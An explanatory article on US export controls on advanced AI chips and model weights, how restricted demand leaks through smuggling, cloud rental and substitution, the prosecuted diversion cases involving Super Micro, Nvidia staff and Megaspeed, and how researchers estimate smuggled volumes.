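# Leakage and illicit circumvention of controls on AI chips, computing power and model weights

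## What is controlled and what counts as leakage

Export controls on artificial intelligence are government restrictions on who may buy advanced AI chips, rent large amounts of computing power or obtain the strongest AI models. The United States has the most far-reaching controls, which date from October 2022 and are aimed mainly at China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. BIS has said they are meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture advanced chips "critical for military advantage".

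A control of this kind forbids a purchase or requires permission for it, but it does not remove the demand. Some would-be buyers give up, some wait, and some get what they wanted another way, through a smuggler, a data centre in a third country, a domestically made chip or a copied model. Leakage is restricted demand that buyers satisfy through a channel that the control does not cover or that its enforcers do not detect, whether or not they break a law.

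### Why chips are the point of control

To build an AI model, a developer needs data, algorithms, computing power (often shortened to "compute") and people who know how to combine them. Training produces a file of learned numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. Chips are the easiest of these for a government to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons. Large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are physical, so a seller can withhold them from a particular customer. Their computing power is easy to measure and report. And a few firms dominate key steps of production, so a government needs the cooperation of only a few companies. Data, algorithms and trained models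 are much harder to restrict, because they are easy to share and one person's use of them leaves no less for anyone else.

The argument holds better for owning chips than for using them. A customer in Shanghai can use a chip in Malaysia remotely, so withholding the hardware from that customer achieves much less. Smaller quantities are also harder to detect. The smuggling allegations in *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of the illegal trade by the research institute Epoch AI, range from a student with six chips to a scheme involving about 80,000. Sastry and colleagues themselves count the incentives for diversion and evasion among the limits of governing AI through compute.

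### What a licence is, and how the rules follow a chip

An export licence is government permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. BIS explains that many goods covered by the US Export Administration Regulations can be transferred abroad without one. Others may need a licence because of their destination, end user or end use, so a shipment to a friendly country may still require permission if the recipient is a restricted company. BIS names such companies on its Entity List. According to BIS, sending a listed organisation anything covered by the regulations requires a licence in most cases, and applications are usually denied.

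How BIS reviews a licence application matters as much as whether it requires one. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses the application unless the applicant can make the case for approval. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. Exporters still need a licence for these chips, but sales that had been nearly banned became possible.

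US rules continue to apply after the first sale. Suppose an American firm sells a server full of AI chips to a company in Singapore. If the Singapore company ships it on to Malaysia, that is a re-export, which BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines as a shipment from one foreign country to another. If the Malaysian recipient passes it to a different firm in the same country, that is an in-country transfer. Under BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016), a change of use also counts as a transfer, even if the server never moves or changes owner. Each of these steps can require its own licence. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to chips that factories outside the United States make with American technology. According to a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the latest BIS rule preserves that provision's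 worldwide scope for advanced chips.

Since 17 November 2023 exporters have also needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company's office or data centre is. In May 2026, after questions from exporters, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the requirement still applied.

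The legal duty still applies when a chip is resold, but the manufacturer does not automatically learn when later owners ship it, and this lack of information causes most of the trouble. The regulations partly compensate by treating awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it. A seller therefore cannot safely ignore warning signs, but somebody still has to discover the shipment. The final sale is also often beyond the reach of American law. Epoch AI points out that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China.

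Diversion means sending a controlled item to a destination, user or use other than the one BIS authorised or the buyer declared. It often happens through transshipment, which is routing goods through a third country on the way to their final destination, though plenty of legitimate trade is transshipped too.

### How the rules measure a chip

A rule that covers "advanced" chips needs a number to say which ones it means. BIS uses total processing performance (TPP). As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) sets out, TPP is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (one multiplication and one addition, the basic step in neural-network arithmetic) times the bit length of the numbers involved:

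TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate rate, in trillions per second × bit length

Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 990 trillion such operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Doubling that and multiplying by eight gives its TPP of roughly 15,832. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000.

Researchers who estimate how much computing power has leaked prefer a simpler unit, the H100-equivalent, which expresses computing capacity as a number of H100s. Epoch AI calculates it from 8-bit operations per second. A count of chips alone can be very misleading, because a B200 counts as roughly 2.3 H100-equivalents, while 400 of the older A100s in one smuggling case count as only 126.

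Chipmakers can design products just below any threshold, and BIS has already had to change what it measures. Its rule of 7 October 2022 used interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. BIS amended that rule in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to Mondaq's legal commentary *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, BIS replaced interconnect speed with performance density, which relates computing power to chip size, and extended licensing to 43 countries because China was obtaining chips through transshipment points.

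### What the United States controlled, and when

Most of the dates below concern hardware, but the government has twice tried to control models directly. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, covered the weights of certain advanced closed models, meaning those whose developers do not publish the weights. In May 2025, the month compliance was due, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The other attempt concerned hosted models, which stay on the developer's machines while customers use them over a network. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a preprint that draws on accounts from a law firm and an industry body, describes a June 2026 Commerce Department order to the AI developer Anthropic.

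| Date | What changed | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS introduces licence requirements for advanced AI chips going to China | BIS |
| October 2023 | BIS covers more chips and more countries | Mondaq |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide chip licensing and a control on model weights; unenforced from May 2025 | Morrison Foerster |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip; the government lifts it in July | Epoch AI |
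| Late 2025 | The government allows sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China; BIS eases its licence review in January 2026 | BIS, for the January change |
| June 2026 | Anthropic needs licences to give foreigners access to its two most advanced models, and withdraws them worldwide | Woodward and Rogoyski |
| 19 November 2026 | Licences for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies above 12,000,000 TPP; BIS removes the control on model weights | Morrison Foerster |

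The controls have changed direction over time, which complicates any count of leakage. An H20 chip that reached China in March 2025 was ordinary trade, but the same chip shipped without a licence in May was contraband. The countries covered also change. The November 2026 rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates.

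### Four kinds of leakage

Illegal diversion is the form of leakage that makes the news. A buyer lies about who will use the chips or where, and the chips end up in China. This is evasion, because it breaks the rules. A good deal of leakage is instead avoidance, which achieves the same result legally.

Renting computing power is the main example of avoiding the controls without clearly breaking them. A company with headquarters in China could not lawfully buy the best American chips in the mid-2020s, but it appeared free to rent time on them abroad, or to move its own work there. The National Law Review links demand for such rentals to the sudden rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top importers of AI chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that "the service of providing computational capacity"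 fell outside its regulations. The November 2026 rule limits such rentals, and BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through third countries. Rentals below the rule's threshold, which equals about 758 H100s, can still be lawful. BIS now also maintains that some larger rentals needed a licence even before the rule, a position Morrison Foerster calls contestable. The line between lawful avoidance and illegal evasion is therefore partly a matter of legal interpretation, and an estimate of leakage that counted only proven crimes would miss much of what the controls were meant to prevent.

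Substitution means turning to a product that the control does not cover. One was the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier limits. Others include Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend series, and some companies in China have designed their own chips and had foreign factories make them. The US government has tried to extend its controls to substitutes. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports a BIS warning that using Ascend chips "risks violating" American regulations. A foreign business that loses access to a hosted American model can also switch to an open-weight one, whose developer publishes the weights for download. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend this hedge to smaller states.

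Model weights, unlike chips, can be stolen by copying, which leaves the original in place. A firm can also acquire some of a stronger model's abilities without holding its weights by training its own model on the stronger model's outputs, a method known as distillation. An inspector can look for missing chips by comparing the servers in a data center with the import records, but this kind of check doesn't work for files, and each copy can easily be copied again. Running a copy still requires chips, so hardware controls also limit the use of copied software to some extent.

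### The leakage rate

The leakage rate, a measure from economics, compares leakage through these channels with what a control achieves. It is the increase in uncontrolled supply that the control causes, divided by the fall in controlled supply.

If a new rule cuts monitored chip purchases by 100 units, and in response smuggling grows by 20 units and rented capacity abroad grows by 30, the leakage rate is (20 + 30) ÷ 100, or 50%. This means buyers have replaced half of what they lost.

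The word "causes" makes the definition hard to apply, because demand for computing power has grown everywhere and some of the 30 rented units might have found customers without any rule. If 10 of them would have, only 40 units count as leakage and the rate drops to 40%. The unit of measurement matters just as much. If the lost purchases and the rented capacity were H100s but the 20 smuggled chips were B200s, which do the work of about 45 H100s, then counting in H100 equivalents raises the original 50% to roughly 75%.

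Calculating a leakage rate from a smuggling total requires dividing it by the fall in China's open purchases. That fall is the number of chips China would have bought if the controls had never existed, minus the number it still bought legally. Nobody can observe the first number. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. This is roughly a third of the country's total computing power, but that share is not a leakage rate. If the controls caused all of the smuggling and open purchases fell by 2 million H100-equivalents, smuggling alone would amount to leakage of 33%. If purchases fell by 4 million, it would amount to about 17%. Both purchase figures are invented for illustration. Epoch AI's estimate also leaves out chips abroad that Chinese customers rent, and including them would raise the rate.

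The formula more or less breaks down for copied models because one stolen file can serve one laboratory or a thousand, so there is no sensible number of "units" to use as the numerator.

### A leaky control and an ineffective one

A leakage rate, even one of 50% or 90%, can overstate how far a control has failed, because it leaves out the higher price of smuggled chips. In the invented case, the 20 smuggled units reached their buyers, but Epoch AI puts resale prices at perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so those units would cost as much as 30 to 40 did before. A laboratory with a fixed budget therefore ends up with fewer chips, even if it can find smugglers to supply every chip it wants.

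Delay has a similar effect. A buyer who needs an extra year to assemble a cluster of H100s may switch it on when competitors are already installing chips with more than twice the capacity. Buyers also cannot easily ask the manufacturer to repair a server that is officially in another country, and they can rent capacity only as long as the provider and the regulator allow it. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule gave data centres that already supplied significant computing power to Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. The leakage rate does not measure any of these disadvantages.

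A control with little leakage may also miss its purpose. If only 10 of the 100 lost units leak back, but all 10 go to a military laboratory that never needed more than 10, the leakage rate is only 10% and the control has still done nothing to limit the laboratory it was meant to restrict. Sastry and colleagues note that specialised military AI may need little computing power, and that governing it will probably take other tools. By contrast, if a company needs all 100 units to train a frontier model and can recover only 50, the control may still hold it back despite a leakage rate of 50%.

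## How restricted chips are diverted through resellers and shell companies

In the known cases, AI chip smuggling began with an ordinary sale. A supplier invoiced a named customer and delivered chips or servers to a place where American rules allowed them, and somebody further along the supply chain sent them to China. Prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan have described this trade in some detail since late 2025, though they have proved only a small part of what they allege.

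### Who knows what at each sale

Nvidia designs its chips and pays factories, mostly those of the Taiwanese company TSMC, to make them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the chips then reach customers. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, while others buy from a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, which puts the chips into finished machines. Others buy from a reseller, usually a small firm, which gets its stock from one of a few large distributors (wholesalers such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro).

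On the longest route, each seller knows little beyond its own customer. Nvidia knows which server builder bought its chips, the builder knows the distributor, the distributor knows the reseller, and the reseller has at least exchanged emails with the company that claims it will use the servers. If that company is a front, only its managers and the brokers they work with know who the real buyer is. The sellers further up the chain rely on documents written by people with a reason to lie, chiefly a statement of who will use the goods and where.

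Even a truthful statement to the builder about a server's destination goes out of date, because it records only where the server was headed when the statement was signed. BIS can consult licence applications and export filings, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these show cumulative past shipments rather than what is in a building now. BIS also does not generally require companies to keep inventory logs, so an inspector who visits months later may have no reliable list to compare with the servers in the racks.

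Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for chips that a distributor or reseller has resold, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips. BIS guidance on this standard requires a seller to inquire when there is a red flag, meaning a sign that something about an order is wrong. It also forbids a seller to "self-blind" by avoiding information that it would otherwise have had.

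Suppose a customer with no known data centre orders 500 servers. The builder has to ask where they will go. If the customer sends a lease for a suitable building, the builder probably won't check whether the lease is genuine unless something else seems suspicious. Because it earns money on the sale, it has little reason to look for further warning signs. The standard therefore works much better against sellers who ask nothing than against those who ask and accept a plausible reply.

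A foreign reseller who sends the chips on to China is also liable, but is harder to investigate and prosecute. BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority, but a criminal case depends on the Justice Department arresting the accused or persuading another country to extradite them. Investigators usually need help from a foreign company's government to see its records.

### Buyers with no business

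The clearest example is a fairly crude scheme in Texas. Alan Hao Hsu and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). The company was founded in 2014 but sat idle until October 2024. It then started ordering chips from a supplier in North Carolina while operating out of a vacant office suite, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. By May 2025 it had bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of chips and had paid $53 million. Prosecutors traced more than $50 million of Hsu's funding to companies and people with links to China, including a Hong Kong logistics firm.

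Hsu had acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the country without a licence. He still sent the first consignment to Singapore, with papers that described it as "Computer Servers", and from there it went on to Hong Kong. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips reached China, not the $160 million reported in headlines. A dormant company with almost no assets of its own obtained $10.8 million of chips in its first deal, so the supplier's check on its customer seems to have failed.

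*Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a Florida case in which prosecutors say the front company posed as an estate agency but had never completed a property deal. They claim it helped ship 400 A100 chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025. Officers stopped two further shipments, one of ten supercomputers and one of 50 H200 chips.

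A seller can catch a false buyer. Gerut also describes three people whom American authorities accused in March 2026 of ordering 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, supposedly for customers in Thailand. About 600 of the servers contained chips that needed a licence for China. The order was larger than everything Hsu tried to buy, but one company's compliance controls stopped it. The group then tried to order 500 more servers, which also failed. If the allegations are right, an ordinary customer check kept well over $100 million of equipment out of the illicit trade, a better result than the published smuggling cases would suggest. Failed orders are rarely reported, so nobody can tell from prosecutions how often such checks succeed.

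### Greg Lui and the declared destination

Hao Global had no visible business, but Greg Lui owned a technology company near Los Angeles called Earthmade Computer. Federal prosecutors charged him in October 2026 with smuggling more than $300 million of restricted hardware to China. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, prosecutors say he gave manufacturers false papers naming users in Malaysia and Singapore, then had freight companies send the servers on. They also say he sold servers to the Chinese government.

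The indictment describes an order for 27 servers with H100 chips, for about $7.6 million. A packing list showed them going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Prosecutors say the servers did go there, but that the stated end user was false. Soon afterwards, they say, one of Lui's associates told a Malaysian government official by email that all 27 had gone to China. If so, the official had a written admission of the diversion while the American manufacturer's file still looked regular.

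A shipment of this kind to Malaysia or Singapore did not need an American licence at the time, so BIS had no application to examine. The main safeguard before export was the manufacturer's inquiry into the end user. The licence requirement of November 2026 closes this gap for Malaysia and Singapore, provided that BIS can tell a real local buyer from a false one.

Lui faces one count each of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiring to launder money. All the claims in the case remain allegations, including the prosecutors' figure of $300 million. The 27 servers account for only about 2.5% of that figure, though prosecutors also cite more than $176 million that Earthmade received in 2024 from two shipment companies in Malaysia.

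### The Super Micro indictment

The largest American prosecution involves insiders at the server manufacturer Super Micro. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The Justice Department describes the case in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

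Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang had executives of a Southeast Asian firm, which the indictment calls "Company-1", order servers as if for the firm's own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and sent them through its Taiwanese facilities to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. The defendants and Company-1 supplied false records so that Super Micro would approve the sales.

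The Justice Department puts Company-1's total server purchases in 2024 and 2025 at about $2.5 billion. Press accounts often give this total as the amount the defendants conspired to smuggle, but the department's figure for servers actually diverted is at least $510 million, and it covers only late April to mid-May 2025. That is about a fifth of the total in roughly three weeks, so a much larger sum over the two years is plausible but not established.

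NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) draws on the indictment to describe how the defendants allegedly got past Super Micro's compliance checks. As Company-1's orders grew, compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. Liaw and Chang are said to have worked to lift the holds. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

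In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say that the machines on display were non-working replicas and that the real ones had already gone to China. They also say that Sun helped prepare some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection that December, and that he posed during the visit as an assistant from the buyer's law firm. Surveillance cameras filmed the preparations. The charges came three months after the inspection.

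The allegations suggest that the company's compliance staff were suspicious enough to stop shipments, and that a member of its board then helped to get them moving again. This differs a little from the view of David Rybicki, a lawyer who specialises in corporate investigations, who told Fortune (2026) that the compliance function had apparently not detected the scheme. A stricter customer questionnaire would not have prevented the board member's alleged intervention, but a rule barring anyone with a stake in the sale from releasing a hold might have.

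Sun has since pleaded guilty. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists his four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. The court is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027, and he has agreed to testify if prosecutors ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang is in Taiwan and still at large, according to EconoTimes. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not prove what Liaw knew or that everything Company-1 bought reached China.

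Super Micro is not a defendant and denies knowing about the operation. Press reports name a Thai company as the intermediary and the Chinese technology group Alibaba as the recipient, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Alibaba denies receiving the servers.

### The Keelung charges

Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people on 24 August 2026 with illegally selling AI servers to Chinese customers. Some of the accused worked for Super Micro. The prosecutors described a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan, surnamed Zhang, as the "central figure". China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), citing the Financial Times, calls the case the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports.

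The case concerns 130 servers containing the B300, one of Nvidia's most advanced chips. According to EconoTimes, prosecutors allege that 74 of them entered China. The case is small compared with the Super Micro indictment, but it matters because the main suspect, Zhang, worked at Nvidia, the only company that takes part in every sale of its chips. If the Keelung prosecutors are right, someone at Nvidia knew the servers' real destination and helped them get there, whereas outsiders tend to assume that diversion starts several sales later. The nine are defendants, and the accusation against Zhang is not a finding about Nvidia as a company.

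### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, was a well-known Nvidia partner. According to C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from trade data and company records, Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of hardware between 2022 and 2025, and press reports describe it as the largest importer of Nvidia equipment in Southeast Asia. C4ADS found a complicated set of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Investigators are trying to establish whether any of the imported equipment went on to China. A cloud company can also serve Chinese customers without sending them any chips, which raises separate legal questions.

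The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) sets out the official timeline, which the Commerce and Justice departments published in November 2026. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list the same month, and the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments announced no charges.

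BIS added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that a Republican senator and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, complained about the delay, and that Bessent also asked whether Nvidia had known its client. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with American controls.

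Experts disagree about how much the listing changes. Chris McGuire, a former White House export-control official, noticed that BIS had left out the Footnote 4 designation, which extends a listing to many foreign-made goods. Since Nvidia's chips come mostly from Taiwan, he argued that the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy them. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says that the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips already covers them. If so, Megaspeed already needed a licence, and the listing means that BIS will now normally refuse it. The omission would matter mainly for weaker chips.

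The Megaspeed case has had large consequences at Nvidia. Chief executive Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of extramarital affairs, including one with Alice Huang (no relation). Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* reports that she took a controlling stake in Megaspeed in 2023 and left the company in August 2025. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang 11 days after he resigned. President Trump says he persuaded the board, but Jensen Huang denies that Trump pressured it, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Nvidia has formed a committee to oversee export compliance, and on 30 November it announced plans to appoint a compliance officer who will report to Jensen Huang and the board.

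Some American officials suspect Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies this, other officials doubt the evidence, and the attorney general has said that investigators have reached no conclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The claim that Megaspeed diverted chips is also unconfirmed. The two claims are independent, since a company could smuggle servers without a spy's help.

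### Small purchases and single shipments

Some of the trade is on a smaller scale. C4ADS searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips came through companies without credentials, as part of much larger contracts. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. Fifty-six chips are too few to train a frontier model but could be enough for a small military application.

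The same researchers used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, slightly less than one of the 27 servers in the Lui indictment. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that hardware worth 38 times as much as all 50 shipments combined went to China in about three weeks.

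C4ADS is right that its figures are almost certainly too low, because it counted only chips that the documents named and would have missed a consignment labelled the way Hsu's was. The 50 shipments show that small diversions recur along several routes, but they are very weak evidence of what share of the trade is small, since a careful smuggler with a large consignment is the least likely to name the chip on the form.

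### What Nvidia has said about smuggling

For most of 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied that there was a problem. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* collects his statements. On 17 May 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Four days earlier, federal agents had seized more than $30 million of equipment from New Jersey warehouses after an undercover agent watched workers replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Prosecutors also say that $510 million of Super Micro servers went to China over a period of weeks that ended shortly before he spoke. Huang may well have known about neither case, but his claim covered the whole market, and Nvidia had information about only part of it.

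In November 2025 he went further, saying that Nvidia had looked into every report and had sampled data centres around the world without finding any diversion. Hsu's guilty plea became public less than three weeks later.

After the Super Micro charges, Nvidia changed its emphasis. In the Axios article *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand*, a spokesperson called unlawful diversion a "losing proposition" because the company does not service or support such systems. Nvidia has also said that its due diligence has led to prosecutions. Losing support is a real disadvantage for the buyer of a large system, but it evidently did not deter whoever funded Hsu, and it has no bearing on whether diversion happens.

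On 29 October 2026 Huang said that Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's chip deployments and "counted every one". Such a count is reassuring only if the chips are genuine and stay where they are. Super Micro's auditors also got a full count. Dan Traficonte of Northeastern University, defending Nvidia, told CBS News that a sophisticated customer could have got away with diversion even if the company had done everything in its power to prevent it.

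Huang was much more careful when he testified under oath to members of two House committees on 1 December. He acknowledged that he had seen reports of smuggling. He said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips, but he did not know why Nvidia had stopped selling to it or recall how many chips it had bought. In his opening statement, quoted by CBS News, he said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any buyer it thought was sending them on to China or would do so.

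That is a claim about what Nvidia believed, whereas his 2025 claim, "There is no diversion," was about where the chips are, and the guilty pleas have disproved it. The new claim is close to the legal test for Nvidia's liability, and it could be true even if every allegation against Megaspeed were true. It would not settle the legal question, though, because investigators can still ask which red flags Nvidia saw and what it did about them.

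### What the cases share and where the checks failed

Southeast Asia appears in nearly all of the American cases. Until November 2026, smugglers could have chips shipped to Malaysia or Singapore without a licence, and both countries had growing data-centre industries, so a large order from either did not look odd.

The payments in the Hsu and Lui cases looked odder than the paperwork. Some of Hsu's funds came from a logistics firm in Hong Kong, and Lui's company allegedly received $176 million from shipment companies in Malaysia. Freight firms do not usually pay for the computers they move. Comparing the payer with the declared user might have raised questions in both cases. Much of the evidence that prosecutors have made public consists of bank transfers, emails, chat messages and camera footage, which a review of export documents would not normally include.

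The table is current as of early December 2026. Where a court has not yet established the charges, the entry in the last column is correct only if they are true.

| Case | Scale | Status | Check that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Hao Global | About $50 million of chips reached China | Both pleaded guilty | The supplier's check on its customer |
| Lui | More than $300 million alleged | Charged in October 2026 | The manufacturers' checks on the end user; the declared destinations needed no licence |
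| Super Micro | $2.5 billion sold to Company-1; at least $510 million allegedly diverted | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang is at large | Insiders helped to lift compliance holds; auditors counted replicas |
| Keelung | 130 servers, of which 74 allegedly entered China | Nine people charged in August 2026 | Internal controls on staff at Nvidia and Super Micro |
| Megaspeed | $4.6 billion of imports; no proven diversion | Criminal investigation; on the Entity List | Not established; Nvidia's vetting of the owners and its count of the chips are both in question |

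## How many chips are smuggled

Court cases show only the smuggling that somebody noticed. To estimate the rest, researchers must combine the evidence they have with an assumption about how much they are missing. The most detailed public estimate, in an April 2026 report by Epoch AI, has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

A smuggled chip leaves the legal supply chain outside China and is then sold or passed to a user inside the country. Epoch AI therefore estimated the total twice, once from reports of chips that went astray (diversion) and once from reports about the Chinese grey market (resale). Both estimates are Monte Carlo simulations, which repeatedly pick a random value for each uncertain input from a range the researchers consider plausible and calculate the total. The spread of these totals gives the interval. The interval therefore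 reflects the researchers' own confidence, and its reliability depends on how well they chose the input ranges.

### Adding up the alleged cases

Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions comes to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case (141,000 H100-equivalents) and the Megaspeed case (111,000) make up almost 90% of the computing power.

Nobody counted either set of chips in China. The Super Micro entry covers everything that Company-1 bought. Prosecutors have put a value on shipments to China amounting to only about a fifth of that, but Epoch AI uses the larger amount because, according to the indictment, most of the servers went there. The Megaspeed entry is the difference between the number of Nvidia processors the company had imported, at least 136,000, and the number Nvidia catalogued at Megaspeed's sites, about 86,000, according to press reports that Epoch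 AI quotes. The other 50,000 may be in China or somewhere that Nvidia did not look.

Epoch AI discounts the list for these doubts. In its simulation, between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and between none and all of the 50,000 missing Megaspeed chips. It then takes off roughly another 20% for inaccurate reporting. With the middle of each range, the arithmetic goes like this:

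- Super Micro: 141,000 × 0.75 ≈ 106,000
- Megaspeed: 111,000 × 0.5 ≈ 55,000
- All other cases: about 30,000
- Total after the reporting discount: 191,000 × 0.8 ≈ 150,000 H100-equivalents

The last step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that authorities or reporters eventually discover. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 25%, and 150,000 ÷ 0.25 is 600,000. The full simulation, which varies all the inputs at once, gives a median of about 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

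The detection rate has more influence on the answer than anything else:

| Assumed detection rate | Total if every allegation is true | Total after the discounts above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 600,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 250,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

The table includes a 60% row because Epoch AI's report gives the range as 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a footnote. The difference matters only at the low end, where it changes the total by about 60,000, and hardly affects the median.

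The two big cases matter nearly as much. If only the $510 million of Super Micro servers reached China, and Megaspeed diverted nothing, the listed cases would total about 59,000 H100-equivalents. At a 25% detection rate, that would imply a total of about 240,000 even without further discounts, below the low end of Epoch AI's published interval.

### Where the 25% comes from

Smuggled chips are easier to detect than to intercept, so a detection rate of 25% is less surprising than it sounds. Customs officers intercept a chip if they stop it on the way, whereas investigators detect it if they learn that it was smuggled, even years later. If the police catch the last of a company's 20 equal shipments, they have intercepted 5% of the chips. If they then learn about the other 19 shipments from the company's invoices and messages, they have detected all of the chips. In the Hsu case, prosecutors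 could put a value on chips that were already in China.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI drew on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it gives detection rates of 25% and 33%. It considers these a better guide than drug smuggling because chip smuggling also involves financial fraud. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, because the known schemes relied on invoices, leases and customer statements that investigators could later check.

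But taxpayers have to file returns, and defrauded investors have a reason to complain. In a chip diversion, the broker and the buyer both get what they want, and few officials are looking. The US had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. This suggests a detection rate below 25%.

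Estimates can also go wrong by confusing the share of smuggling schemes detected with the share of chips detected. Suppose one scheme smuggles 80,000 chips and nine others smuggle 1,000 each, and investigators find only the largest. They have found 10% of the schemes but 90% of the chips. Dividing 80,000 by 10% would give 800,000 chips, about nine times the true total. If the rates for tax evasion and fraud count offenders rather than money, Epoch AI may have made a milder version of this mistake, because large schemes are probably easier to notice than small ones.

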